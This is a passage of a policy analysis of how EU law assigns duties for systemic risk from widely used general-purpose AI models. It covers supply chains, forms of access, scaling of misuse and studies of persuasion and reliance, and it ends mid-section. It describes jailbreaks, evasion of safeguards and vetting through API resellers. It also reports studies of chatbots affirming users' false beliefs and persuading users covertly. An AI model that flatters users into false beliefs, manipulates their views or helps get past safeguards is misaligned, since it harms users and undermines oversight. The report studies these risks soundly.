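# How regulation assigns responsibility for systemic risk from widely accessible general-purpose AI models

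## Models, access and the companies involved

A general-purpose AI model can perform many tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. CTV News reported that OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its models reached more than one billion active users and more than two million businesses. A flaw or dangerous ability in a model with that many users could affect a whole society, so EU lawmakers have written duties to reduce what they call systemic risk. Deciding who bears those duties is difficult because several companies are usually involved between training a model and delivering its output to a user.

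### From the training run to the reader

Suppose a developer trains a language model. Training sets the model's parameters (or weights), the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The developer offers the model to the public in a chatbot app, and to other companies through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the developer's servers and receive the model's answer. A second company fine-tunes the model by training it further on contracts and court filings. A third company builds the result into a drafting assistant for lawyers, and a law firm buys the assistant for its staff. One of the lawyers asks it to summarise a recent judgment, and it produces an incorrect summary. The lawyer posts the summary on a social network, whose recommendation software shows it to half a million people.

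Companies already sell AI legal assistants built by fine-tuning general-purpose models. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) uses them as its example of a product made jointly by a model developer and a downstream firm. The developer supplies the base model and the computers used for fine-tuning, while the downstream firm supplies its data and knowledge of the field. The developer earns money from the fine-tuning and can monitor it because it runs on the developer's computers.

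A model needs other software around it before anyone can use it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker et al., 2026) defines a model, for today's neural networks, as the trained parameters, or weights, and the architecture, which specifies how to compute with them. A system is one or more models plus an interface to the outside world and the configuration that connects the parts. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, makes the same distinction in *Recital 97*, under which a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. Under the paper's definitions, the model includes the weights and any small trained add-on that adjusts them. The system also includes the system prompt (standing instructions that a company places before every conversation), any database that the software consults while answering, and usually the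 filters that block dangerous requests.

The names for most of the parties come from the AI Act. *Article 3*, the definitions page of the European Commission's online guide to the Act, defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. The developer in the example is the provider of both the model and the chatbot. The company behind the drafting assistant is a downstream provider because its system contains a model. The law firm is a deployer because it uses an AI system under its own authority. Someone who uses the chatbot for private purposes is not a deployer, since the definition excludes personal, non-professional use.

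The company that did the fine-tuning is a downstream modifier, a term the Act does not define. A modifier does not automatically take on a provider's duties. According to *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

Hosts and platforms also matter. A host stores or runs a model that someone else made and rents out its use. The Act does not list hosts as such among its operators. A platform, such as the social network in the example, stores what its users post and spreads it to the public. The EU regulates platforms under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, which places its heaviest duties on those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU.

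### A real chain

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, launched a coding model called Composer 2. Users found references in it to Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and pressed Cursor to explain. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, Cursor then confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters. Cursor accessed the model through a hosting company, Fireworks AI, under a commercial partnership, according to a Moonshot statement reproduced in Willison (2026).

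Moonshot is the developer here, and Fireworks is the host. Cursor is both modifier and downstream provider, and a software firm that gives the editor to its programmers is a deployer. Cursor did not mention Kimi in its launch announcement, so a firm that relied on the announcement would not have learned whose model Cursor had built on.

The case also bears on when adapting a model amounts to making a new one. A Cursor executive, Lee Robinson, said that only about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 came from the base model, which would mean that Cursor's own training used about three times as much computation as Moonshot's. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a modifier becomes a provider at one-third of the original model's training compute. If Robinson's figure is right, Cursor used about nine times that threshold and would count as a provider of the modified model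 if it places the model on the EU market. Most fine-tuning uses far less compute than the threshold.

The industry is more complex than even this chain suggests. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents from November 2022 to October 2026 to map a network of about 9,700 organisations. They started their searches from 36 model providers, so the map is most detailed around the big developers, and it misses private deals. They prefer "network" to "chain" because one firm often fills several roles (OpenAI does research, provides models and operates a chatbot) and because user data flows back to improve the models upstream. They argue that responsibility becomes fragmented when many organisations jointly produce a system, and that a regulator needs to know how they are linked before it can tell where intervening would do the most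 good.

A court in Shanghai faced a small version of that problem in September 2025. Two developers had built AlienChat, a subscription chatbot, on another company's language model, and it routinely produced sexually explicit text. According to Sun and colleagues, the defendants argued that the model already had this ability and their app merely exposed it. The court examined what the developers had added, including altered system prompts and their configuration of the safety constraints, and convicted them of producing obscene materials for profit. They have appealed. The court's reasoning fits cases where an app's builders elicited the behaviour. It is less useful where a model would cause the same harm through any interface, and there the model's developer is the more obvious party to act.

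### Three forms of access

A developer's ability to deal with a harm depends heavily on how people access the model. The Commission's guidance nevertheless treats an app, an API and a download alike as ways of placing a model on the market.

| Form of access | What the developer can see | What it can limit | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own app | Accounts and conversations | Individual users, requests and features | The model, for every user at once |
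| API | Requests and the paying customer, but seldom the customer's own users | The customer's volume and types of request | The customer's access, or a version of the model |
| Downloadable weights | At most, downloads from its own page | Permitted uses, through a licence it can enforce in court | Future downloads from its own page, but no existing copy |

The first two forms already operate on a very large scale. OpenAI told reporters in late 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. OpenAI (2025) reported that four million developers had built with its tools and that its API handled six billion tokens (fragments of text about the size of a short word) a minute. Businesses can use either form, since OpenAI sells both a workplace version of ChatGPT and direct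 use of its models through the developer platform.

An API gives the developer less visibility and control than the table may suggest. The customer designs the interface and holds the user accounts, so the developer may not know whether a nurse or a teenager asked a question about drug doses. Privacy terms may also restrict what the developer can store or read. The developer's strongest remedy is to cut off the customer, but doing so over a few abusive users takes the model away from everyone else who relies on the customer's product. The customer could close only the abusive accounts, which is a reason to give it some of the duty.

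When a model's weights can be downloaded, the developer loses nearly all of this. The downloaded file does not include the filters around the developer's own app. It does include any caution trained into the weights, but Sun and colleagues note that a little further training, at small cost, can be enough to get past it.

Large models need expensive hardware, and many customers rent an open-weight model from a host instead of running it themselves. The host can see their requests and refuse them, much as a developer can with its own API. Sometimes two companies are involved in the hosting. Microsoft lists Kimi K2.5 in its cloud catalogue, but Fireworks runs it. In *FW Kimi K2.5*, Microsoft warns that data passes between the two firms and leaves customers to judge whether that suits their own compliance rules. Users who have the hardware can avoid a host's oversight by running the model themselves.

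### Risk, and what "systemic" meant in finance

In the definitions the European Commission publishes, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, which gives a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing €1 million the same expected cost as a certain loss of €1,000. The Act does not prescribe multiplication, and a regulator may reasonably fear a rare disaster more than a steady small loss. The definition does not mention the number of users, but more users can raise both the probability, because there are more occasions for something to go wrong, and the severity, because a single failure can hurt more people at once.

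The term "systemic risk" comes from finance. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces the idea to the Great Depression, its formal definitions to the 1980s and 1990s, and its arrival in policy to the Lamfalussy Report of 1990. The standard illustration is the bank run. A bank lends its depositors' money for years but promises to repay them on demand. If depositors suspect the bank is failing, each has a reason to withdraw before the others do, and the withdrawals can bring down a bank that would otherwise have survived. To raise cash, the bank sells assets at low prices. Other banks that hold similar assets, or that have lent to the first one, then take losses, and their depositors begin to worry.

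Researchers who studied the bank runs of the 1930s found that local failures set off cascades of this kind. The 2008 crisis began with losses on American mortgages and spread through securities that institutions around the world held and their loans to one another.

Two much-cited definitions of systemic risk grew out of this history. Kaufman and Scott, whom Hacker and colleagues quote, define it as the chance that a whole system breaks down, not just one of its parts. Schwarcz, writing after 2008, stresses that one event sets off successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets. EU law defined it in 2010 as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. Under all three definitions, a large loss is not enough. A bank can fail at enormous cost to its owners without causing a systemic event if the failure doesn't spread.

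The EU then brought the term "systemic risk" into digital law and changed its meaning. The Digital Services Act lists kinds of harm that very large platforms must assess, such as the spread of illegal content, rather than giving a single definition. The AI Act defines the term and ties it to the capabilities of the most advanced models and to harm that can spread through products built on them. Hacker and colleagues call the spread of harm between a platform's users horizontal, and its spread from a model into other companies' services vertical. A model built into a platform can produce both. Their example is Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which generated sexual images of people without their consent on a service where the images could reach millions.

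Hacker and colleagues think the AI Act's version of systemic risk departs too far from the original concept in finance. They argue that the original concerned connections between institutions, while the Act starts from the properties of a single component. The objection is serious, but a model shared by hundreds of products is itself a connection between them. If the model has a fault, the products can all fail together, as banks holding the same mortgage securities did, and Hacker and colleagues' own framework counts this as a systemic risk. A difference that is harder to reconcile is that a banking collapse is visible when it happens, while damage to public debate or children's health, which the Digital Services Act also covers, may build up for years without any one moment of failure. This makes it harder to establish that the risk existed and whose product caused it.

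Two questions remain. Does the risk from a general-purpose model rise with the number of people who use it? And which of the companies that train the model or supply it to users must act on that risk?

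## How more users lead to more misuse

The simplest argument that risk grows with use concerns people who set out to do harm. If a fixed share of the population would use a model for fraud, hacking or worse, a model with more users has more of these people among them. The argument amounts to a multiplication:

> Expected harm = users × share who attempt harm × attempts each × added chance of success × damage per success

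The chance of success must be the chance the model adds, because some attempts would succeed without it. In an invented example, a chatbot has 100 million users, and 1,000 of them (one in 100,000) use it to defraud people. Each makes 50 attempts a year, for a total of 50,000. If the model raises the chance of success by two percentage points, it causes 1,000 extra frauds a year, which cost €5 million at €5,000 each. With twice as many users of the same kind, the cost would be €10 million, because the harm is proportional to the number of users, at five cents per user.

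An average suits fraud, where the losses are many and small. With a rare catastrophe, such as an epidemic that someone starts deliberately, people mostly want to know whether it will happen at all. Let q be the chance that any one user causes a catastrophe in a given year with the model's help. The chance that this user does not is 1 − q. If users act independently, the chance that none of N users does is (1 − q) multiplied by itself N times, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − q)^N. With q at one in a billion, the results are:

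| Users | Chance of at least one catastrophe | Expected number of catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 100 million | about 10% | 0.1 |
| 1 billion | 63% | 1 |
| 5 billion | 99% | 5 |

The probability of at least one catastrophe rises almost in proportion to the number of users at first, then levels off because it cannot pass 100%, while the expected number of catastrophes keeps rising. No test before release could detect a one-in-a-billion chance per user, yet that chance would matter a great deal at the scale of the largest chatbots. But nobody has measured q, the chance per user, for any model, and one in a billion is an arbitrary choice. If q were one in a trillion, the probability of at least one catastrophe among a billion users would be only 0.1%.

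### Where the calculation can go wrong

Users are not independent if they share methods. The usual example is a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Suppose that in 99 years out of 100 no jailbreak works and q is zero, but in the other year a working one circulates and q is one in ten million. The average is still one in a billion. With a billion users, the chance of a catastrophe in any given year falls from 63% to 1%, but the bad year would have about a hundred catastrophes. This dependence flattens the curve in the table and makes the worst outcome far worse.

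More users also make it more likely that somebody will find a jailbreak. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sets out how a developer might argue that its safeguards keep novices from making a dangerous pathogen. It treats attempts as independent but warns that release lets many more people look for jailbreaks. Those who find one may mean no harm and simply post it. If each user has a small chance of finding and publishing a jailbreak, the chance that one exists grows roughly in proportion to the number of users, and so does the number of people who could exploit it. This part of the harm therefore grows with the square of the number of users, so doubling the users quadruples it. Once a jailbreak almost certainly exists, harm again grows in proportion to the number of users, but more steeply than at first.

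A developer can interrupt this process if it repairs the flaw in time. In the safety case's simulation, which uses example values, the risk takes three months to cross the developer's limit after a universal jailbreak appears, because making a pathogen is slow. A developer that commits to correcting dangerous deployments within one month would therefore act in time, but that would be too slow to prevent a harm that takes only an afternoon to carry out.

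The assumption that q is the same for every user is also doubtful. People determined to attack someone look for tools, so they may be among the first million users or buy access from one of them. If 900 of the world's 1,000 most dangerous attackers are already in that first million, growth to a billion users adds at most another 100. The curve then rises steeply at the start and is almost flat afterwards. Opportunists try a scam because a free app on their phone makes it easy, so their number grows with the total number of users. The straight line is therefore more plausible for petty fraud than for sophisticated attacks.

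Automation also weakens the link between harm and the number of attackers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that if AI agents run attacks autonomously, the volume of attacks may depend more on the model's capabilities than on how many people are attacking. One person with enough computing power could then carry out as many attacks as thousands of people.

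Finally, even a model with a billion users adds no misuse if every attacker among them already had an equally useful tool. Developers have begun to test whether new models help attackers more than existing ones do. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus with the help of either the new model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3. Beam helped slightly less, but the sample was small and contained an outlier, and the report concluded only that neither model helped novices materially.

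### Putting numbers on misuse

Several groups have tried to estimate the numbers being multiplied, mostly for cyberattacks. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) broke the risk of phishing attacks on a large US company into the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of completing each of three steps, and the damage. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) turned this approach into a procedure of first estimating the harm without AI, then asking experts how AI would change each factor.

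The fullest application comes from the research organisation SaferAI and its partners. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of attacks, from simple phishing to espionage by states. One covers ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, in which criminals copy a firm's data, encrypt its systems and demand payment. Without AI, the estimate is:

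> 10 criminal groups × 200 attacks each × 6.4% chance of success × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The damage figure combines $650,000 for recovery with an average ransom of $165,000, assuming 30% of victims pay. The chance of a successful attack is the product of the chances of completing each step, which include breaking in, gaining administrator rights and moving through the network, so small improvements compound. If AI made each of five steps 10% more likely to succeed, the whole attack would become 61% more likely to succeed.

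Murray and colleagues estimated the effect of AI by asking nine human experts about the ransomware scenario and having a language model play five different experts for all nine scenarios. They drew 100,000 random combinations of the simulated experts' answers. The most likely total for the ransomware scenario was $103 million a year with the AI of late 2025, in a range from $9 million to $1.7 billion. With an AI able to solve every task in two hacking benchmarks, the most likely total was $196 million, and the top of the range was $2.9 billion.

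The $102 million and $103 million figures are different kinds of estimate, so the small gap between them doesn't show that AI added almost nothing. The lower figure is the product of best guesses, while the higher one is the peak of a very lopsided distribution whose average is much larger. When Murray and colleagues compared averages, they found that AI raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The human experts predicted much larger increases than the simulated experts, in some cases more than ten times larger. Because the estimates differ so much, the results are better evidence about which factors matter than about how much harm to expect, and Murray and colleagues call them illustrative.

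Their models can show what happens when AI improves, but not what happens when a given AI goes from a million users to a billion. The models start from the number of attackers, which is the product of the first two factors in the basic formula, and assume that every attacker can get unrestricted use of a capable model. Murray and colleagues considered adding a factor for the chance of getting such access, but left it out because they thought determined attackers could already get past most safeguards.

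Anterola and colleagues estimate how much a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add to the cost of cybercrime if anyone could use it through an API. They start from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year and divide that among ten kinds of attack. For password theft by phishing, they assume 80 million attempts a year without AI and 20% more with it. At a 12% success rate and $10,000 per successful attempt, the extra 16 million attempts add $19.2 billion. The added cost across all ten kinds is $67.9 billion.

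Nearly all the inputs are the researchers' own guesses, as they say repeatedly. The main exception is a test on a simulated company network, where Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in six of ten runs. The total depends little on that result. It would still be $49.9 billion if the model had completed no attacks, because most of the harm comes from phishing, email fraud and other low-skill crime. That low-skill crime causes most of the harm is itself an assumption about how the $500 billion divides. If it is right, mass access matters a great deal, because low-skill criminals are the people most likely to be added as the number of users grows.

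The numerical evidence is even weaker for biological weapons. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) proposes a score analogous to the expected casualties per incident, but Anterola and colleagues judged that there was too little evidence to support a numerical limit. So q is least known for the catastrophes where the table above matters most.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on defence against hacking, announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported the NCSC's explanation that attackers were using software security firms had designed to test their clients' defences. The software lets AI agents carry out intrusions, and attackers ran it on cheap open models or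 on commercial models through illegal resellers of API access. The attacks became faster, more persistent and less expensive, but the NCSC saw no new kinds of weakness being exploited and no new capability in the tools.

In the formula, the change was mainly in attempts per attacker. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, had likewise predicted faster attacks on a larger scale, with no great change in what attackers want. By contrast, the simulated experts of 2025 did not make attempts per attacker the largest source of change in any of the nine scenarios, partly because more attempts bring a greater risk of being caught. The NCSC's account also shows a gap in tests that compare a new model's abilities with those of older tools, because an attack that was already possible can still do far more damage when it becomes easy enough to repeat a thousand times.

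Japan has published the most detailed figures. The Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a summary of recent trends in data breaches, counts the reports of unauthorised access that companies sent to the regulator. There were 166 in April, 235 in August, 303 in September (about 10 a day) and 830 in the first 16 days of October (52 a day). Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), citing Kyodo News, put the total for the whole previous financial year at 1,256.

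The Japanese figures show that reports of breaches surged, but they are weak evidence of the cause. They are preliminary and are organized by the date of the report, which may be well after the attack. A company and its contractor may both report the same incident, so one attack on a popular supplier could produce many entries. The news site Nippon.com, in *Double Trouble* (2026), described many of the attacks as powered by AI tools, but the regulator's table does not mention AI, so it can't be used to work out how many were.

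The British statement does identify AI, and it names two forms of access that a developer does not control. But it gives no count of attacks or attackers, and models improved, prices fell, and the attack software spread at about the same time. The number of people using AI cannot explain a fivefold rise within weeks, since OpenAI alone had already announced more than a billion users in July. A better explanation is that a fairly small group gained cheap use of capable agents. If so, the autumn's attacks are evidence that access matters, but also evidence against measuring it by total users. Testing this explanation would require records linking individual attacks to the model and account behind them, and the agencies have not published any.

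### What defenders gain

The discussion so far has covered only how AI helps attackers, but it also helps defenders. A bank's security team can use the same model as a thief to find and repair flaws or recognise fraudulent emails. Murray and colleagues left these gains out because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster. Anterola and colleagues also set them to zero in their main estimate, but tested how much this assumption affected the result. If defenders offset three-quarters of the added low-skill crime, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion.

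Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides grow stronger together. Their model of hacking concerns zero-days, flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a program contains V flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, each at random. The defender fixes whatever it finds, so each of the attacker's flaws has a chance of (V − D)/V of remaining open. The attacker can expect to have

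> A × (V − D) / V

usable flaws. In a program with 100 flaws, if both sides find 10, the attacker has 9 it can use. If both find 50, it has 25. If both find 90, it is back to 9, and if both find all 100, it has none. Investment by both sides helps the attacker at first, because the two are unlikely to find the same flaws, and later helps the defender, who runs out of flaws to miss. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a defender with enough troops can cover the whole front.

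If wider access strengthens attackers and defenders equally, harm could therefore rise with the number of users and then fall. Widely used models might even make harm start falling sooner. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that defenders benefit when both sides tend to discover the same flaws, which is more likely if they use the same model.

In November 2026, there was evidence that defenders were fixing software flaws in large numbers. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had repaired more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

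The NCSC's warning three weeks later was about attacks on old weaknesses. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula treats finding a flaw as the same as fixing it, but a fix protects only those who install it, which may take a hospital or small firm months. The formula also requires the number of flaws to be limited, but developers write new code every day, and phishing emails exploit people's trust, which no update can fix. Defenders with large security teams probably gain from wide access to AI, but organisations that already struggled to keep up are likely to lose, so an average across both groups would hide most of the harm.

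### Changing who the users are

A developer can reduce misuse without accepting fewer users by reducing the share of them who are able to do harm. Suppose the chatbot with 1,000 fraudsters among its 100 million users also helps with hacking, and 1,000 other users want that help for attacks. The developer puts the hacking features behind an identity check. If only 1% of the would-be attackers pass, the share of users who could misuse those features falls from one in 100,000 to one in ten million. Users without access to the hacking features can still use the chatbot for everything else, so the total stays at 100 million.

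This arrangement is called tiered access. OpenAI adopted a version of it in April 2026, when it rated the hacking ability of GPT-5.5 as "High" and launched a Trusted Access programme. Anterola and colleagues estimated how different forms of access would change the harm from a model at the level of Mythos Preview. In the table, 1 is the exposure attackers would have through a public API.

| Form of access | Exposure to low-skill attackers | Exposure to state attackers | Added harm per year |
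|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | 1 | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| API with safety filters | 0.6 | 0.45 | $39.3 billion |
| API for vetted customers | 0.001 | 0.09 | $0.32 billion |

Vetting cuts the estimate by more than 99%. About three-quarters of the reduction comes from low-skill crime, and most of the rest from ransomware and data theft against large companies. The researchers assume that almost all state hackers would pass the check, because they can pose as a legitimate company. They also assume that monitoring and limits on use would provide most of the remaining protection. These numbers are also guesses, which Anterola and colleagues offer as targets for an auditor to check. They calculate that safeguards would have to remove about 98.5% of public exposure to bring the added harm below $1 billion a year.

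Checks also work by wasting attackers' time. In the model used in *An Example Safety Case*, someone who needs 100 hours with an unprotected assistant must also spend time evading the safeguards, which includes replacing banned accounts. If evasion takes three hours for every hour of useful work, a person who gives up after 100 hours has done only a quarter of the work. The developer estimates the extra time by paying testers to break the safeguards, and *An Example Safety Case* suggests having a separate team measure how long it takes to get past an identity check after a ban.

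Both approaches work only if the person who passed the check is the person using the model. Through the resellers that the NCSC described, one verified account can serve hundreds of buyers whom the developer never sees. Limits on request volume would help, since an account with hundreds of hidden users looks unusual. Vetting has no effect on open models that people run on their own computers. Attackers who fail vetting may switch to one of these, in which case vetting prevents only the additional harm they could have done with the better model.

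Strict vetting can also hinder defence. A large bank can prove who it is and why it wants help finding flaws, but a volunteer who maintains widely used free software may have no employer or security credentials to show, and may abandon the application. If enough volunteers like this lose access, defenders will find fewer flaws.

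## How ordinary use adds up and shared errors spread

Vetting users does not prevent harm that arises when everyone means well. Such harm can grow with use, either because a model's slight effects on each person accumulate or because many people rely on the same model and encounter the same error.

### Small effects on many people

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes how harm can accumulate. A chat assistant influences which information its users see and how it is presented, which gradually affects what they know and believe. A single conversation may matter very little, but if the model leans consistently in one direction and millions of people use it, the small changes could add up to a change in public opinion or culture.

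They give four examples. A model that argues against AI regulation whenever the subject comes up could sway some voters. One that uses gender stereotypes when helping people write stories could reinforce them. A model that treats American customs as the norm could make cultures more alike and serve people from elsewhere less well. One that gives misleading answers about climate change could spread misconceptions. None of these biases requires advanced capabilities, so an old model with 100 million users could do more of this harm than a frontier model with 10,000. Whether the AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers the old model is a separate legal question.

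Röttger and colleagues consider these risks less severe than those from dangerous capabilities, because wide use alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They also think the risks are "almost certainly materialising right now", because so many people already use the models. However, wide use is not enough to establish that, because effects accumulate only if they push in the same direction. If one popular model leans left and another leans right, or if a model mostly agrees with whatever each user already thinks, average opinion may hardly move, although people may become more polarised. Estimating the total effect therefore requires measuring the size and direction of the effect on each user before multiplying by the number of users.

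### Multiplying a small share by a large number

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) provides the best-known figures for such a calculation. The company estimated the share of ChatGPT users in a given week whose conversations showed signs of serious distress or unusual attachment. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites a press figure of more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users at about that time.

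| Possible sign in conversations | Share of weekly users | Number among 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several signs, so adding the rows would count some people more than once. Multiplying a weekly figure by 52 would also overcount, since many of the same people probably appear week after week. With the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI reported in late 2026, the same shares would give 840,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.8 million with signs of suicidal planning, but there is no reason to assume the shares have stayed the same.

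Detection errors also matter a lot when the signs are this rare. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If its software wrongly flagged one user in 10,000, the error would add 80,000 people to a row of the table.

More importantly, the figures do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. As OpenAI itself points out, some people in any population of 800 million will be psychotic or suicidal in a given week, and some of them will write about it to a chatbot. As with misuse, only the harm that the chatbot adds counts. If one in ten of the 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania would have been well without ChatGPT, it would be responsible for 56,000 cases. If it persuaded enough people to see a doctor early, it could reduce the total. Estimating the effect would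 require a comparison, for instance with similar people who do not use a chatbot, and OpenAI's figures do not include one.

The company does control how its model replies. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 made replies that fell short of its own standards 65% less common in conversations about severe mental illness or suicide, and about 80% less common in those about emotional reliance. A single change to a shared model can therefore reduce harm for every user at once, or increase it if the change is careless.

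### Reliance in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues, of Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the research group ACS, studied interactions between users and a chatbot more directly. They used a privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Language models classified the conversations. On a test set, more than 95% of the main model's ratings were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale.

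Researchers looked for Claude conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's own moral judgement, or lead the user to act against their own values. They found severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076% of conversations. Typically, Claude had emphatically agreed with a user's false belief rather than inventing a falsehood. One such belief was that relatives and intelligence agencies were conspiring against the user. The researchers calculated that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of this kind.

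Sharma and colleagues also searched for signs that potential harm had become actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written for them. They found distorted beliefs of this kind in 0.048% of conversations and regretted or misguided actions in 0.018%. At 100 million conversations a day, those rates would mean about 48,000 and 18,000 conversations daily. The researchers regard their rates as lower bounds because people who regret following advice seldom return to tell the chatbot. But even a small rate of false alarms would inflate the figures. The rates also count conversations rather than people, so one person in a long crisis could account for dozens.

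The rates varied widely by subject. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and under 1% of those about software. Software conversations made up around 40% of all use. Two models with equal numbers of users could therefore cause very different amounts of harm if one mainly served programmers and the other mainly served people seeking relationship advice.

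Market pressure may not correct the problem. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Between late 2024 and late 2025, such conversations also became more common among those with user feedback, though a change in who gave feedback could explain the rise.

### Persuasion in experiments and in daily life

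The evidence on political influence is stronger in one respect, because researchers can randomly assign people to talk to a persuasive chatbot or a neutral one. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants talked with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The most advanced models moved opinion by roughly 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group, in conversations averaging nine minutes. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

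Hackenburg and colleagues found that the models persuaded people mainly by filling conversations with factual claims. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. The training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so a company that trained a model to win arguments could spread misinformation without intending to.

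*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a later set of experiments comparing AI with people who persuade professionally or competitively, in which 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters, even though the debaters had helped choose the issues, had researched them in advance and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The AI's advantage came from the amount of information it could deliver. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than coached debaters.

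When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They suggest that mass persuasion may depend more on how many people a message reaches than on how persuasive it is, which would make the number of users more important than these large effects imply. However, all of these experiments guaranteed that a political conversation took place.

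In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens without that guarantee. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot for all eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

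The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on payments of $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, which is well within the margin of error, and the open conversation would have shifted it by 21 points.

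Part of the explanation is that the chatbot rarely had an opening to mention basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. The mentions also did little to persuade people. Participants whose habits gave the chatbot more openings saw more than twice as many persuasive conversations but changed their minds no more than the others. Participants in the covert group were somewhat more likely to rate the chatbot as biased and less inclined to keep using it, so a company that pushed harder would risk losing customers.

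A one-point shift could still matter if many people use the same chatbot. Suppose 20 million of a country's 50 million voters do. If the chatbot moved 1% of its users towards one side, that side would gain 200,000 votes, enough to decide a close election. Velez and colleagues agree that effects of this size could matter in such a race. But they chose an issue on which few people have firm views, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive ones. They also paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. An accidental bias of the kind Röttger and colleagues have in mind would probably shift views less than a deliberate instruction to argue. But it could affect hundreds of issues for years, and no experiment has run for that long.

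### When errors arrive together

A shared error, like a shared jailbreak, can concentrate harm in a few bad periods without changing the average. Suppose a million people use a model, and each has a 1% chance each month of being harmed by one of its mistakes, for example by taking the wrong dose of a medicine. The expected number of people harmed is 10,000 a month.

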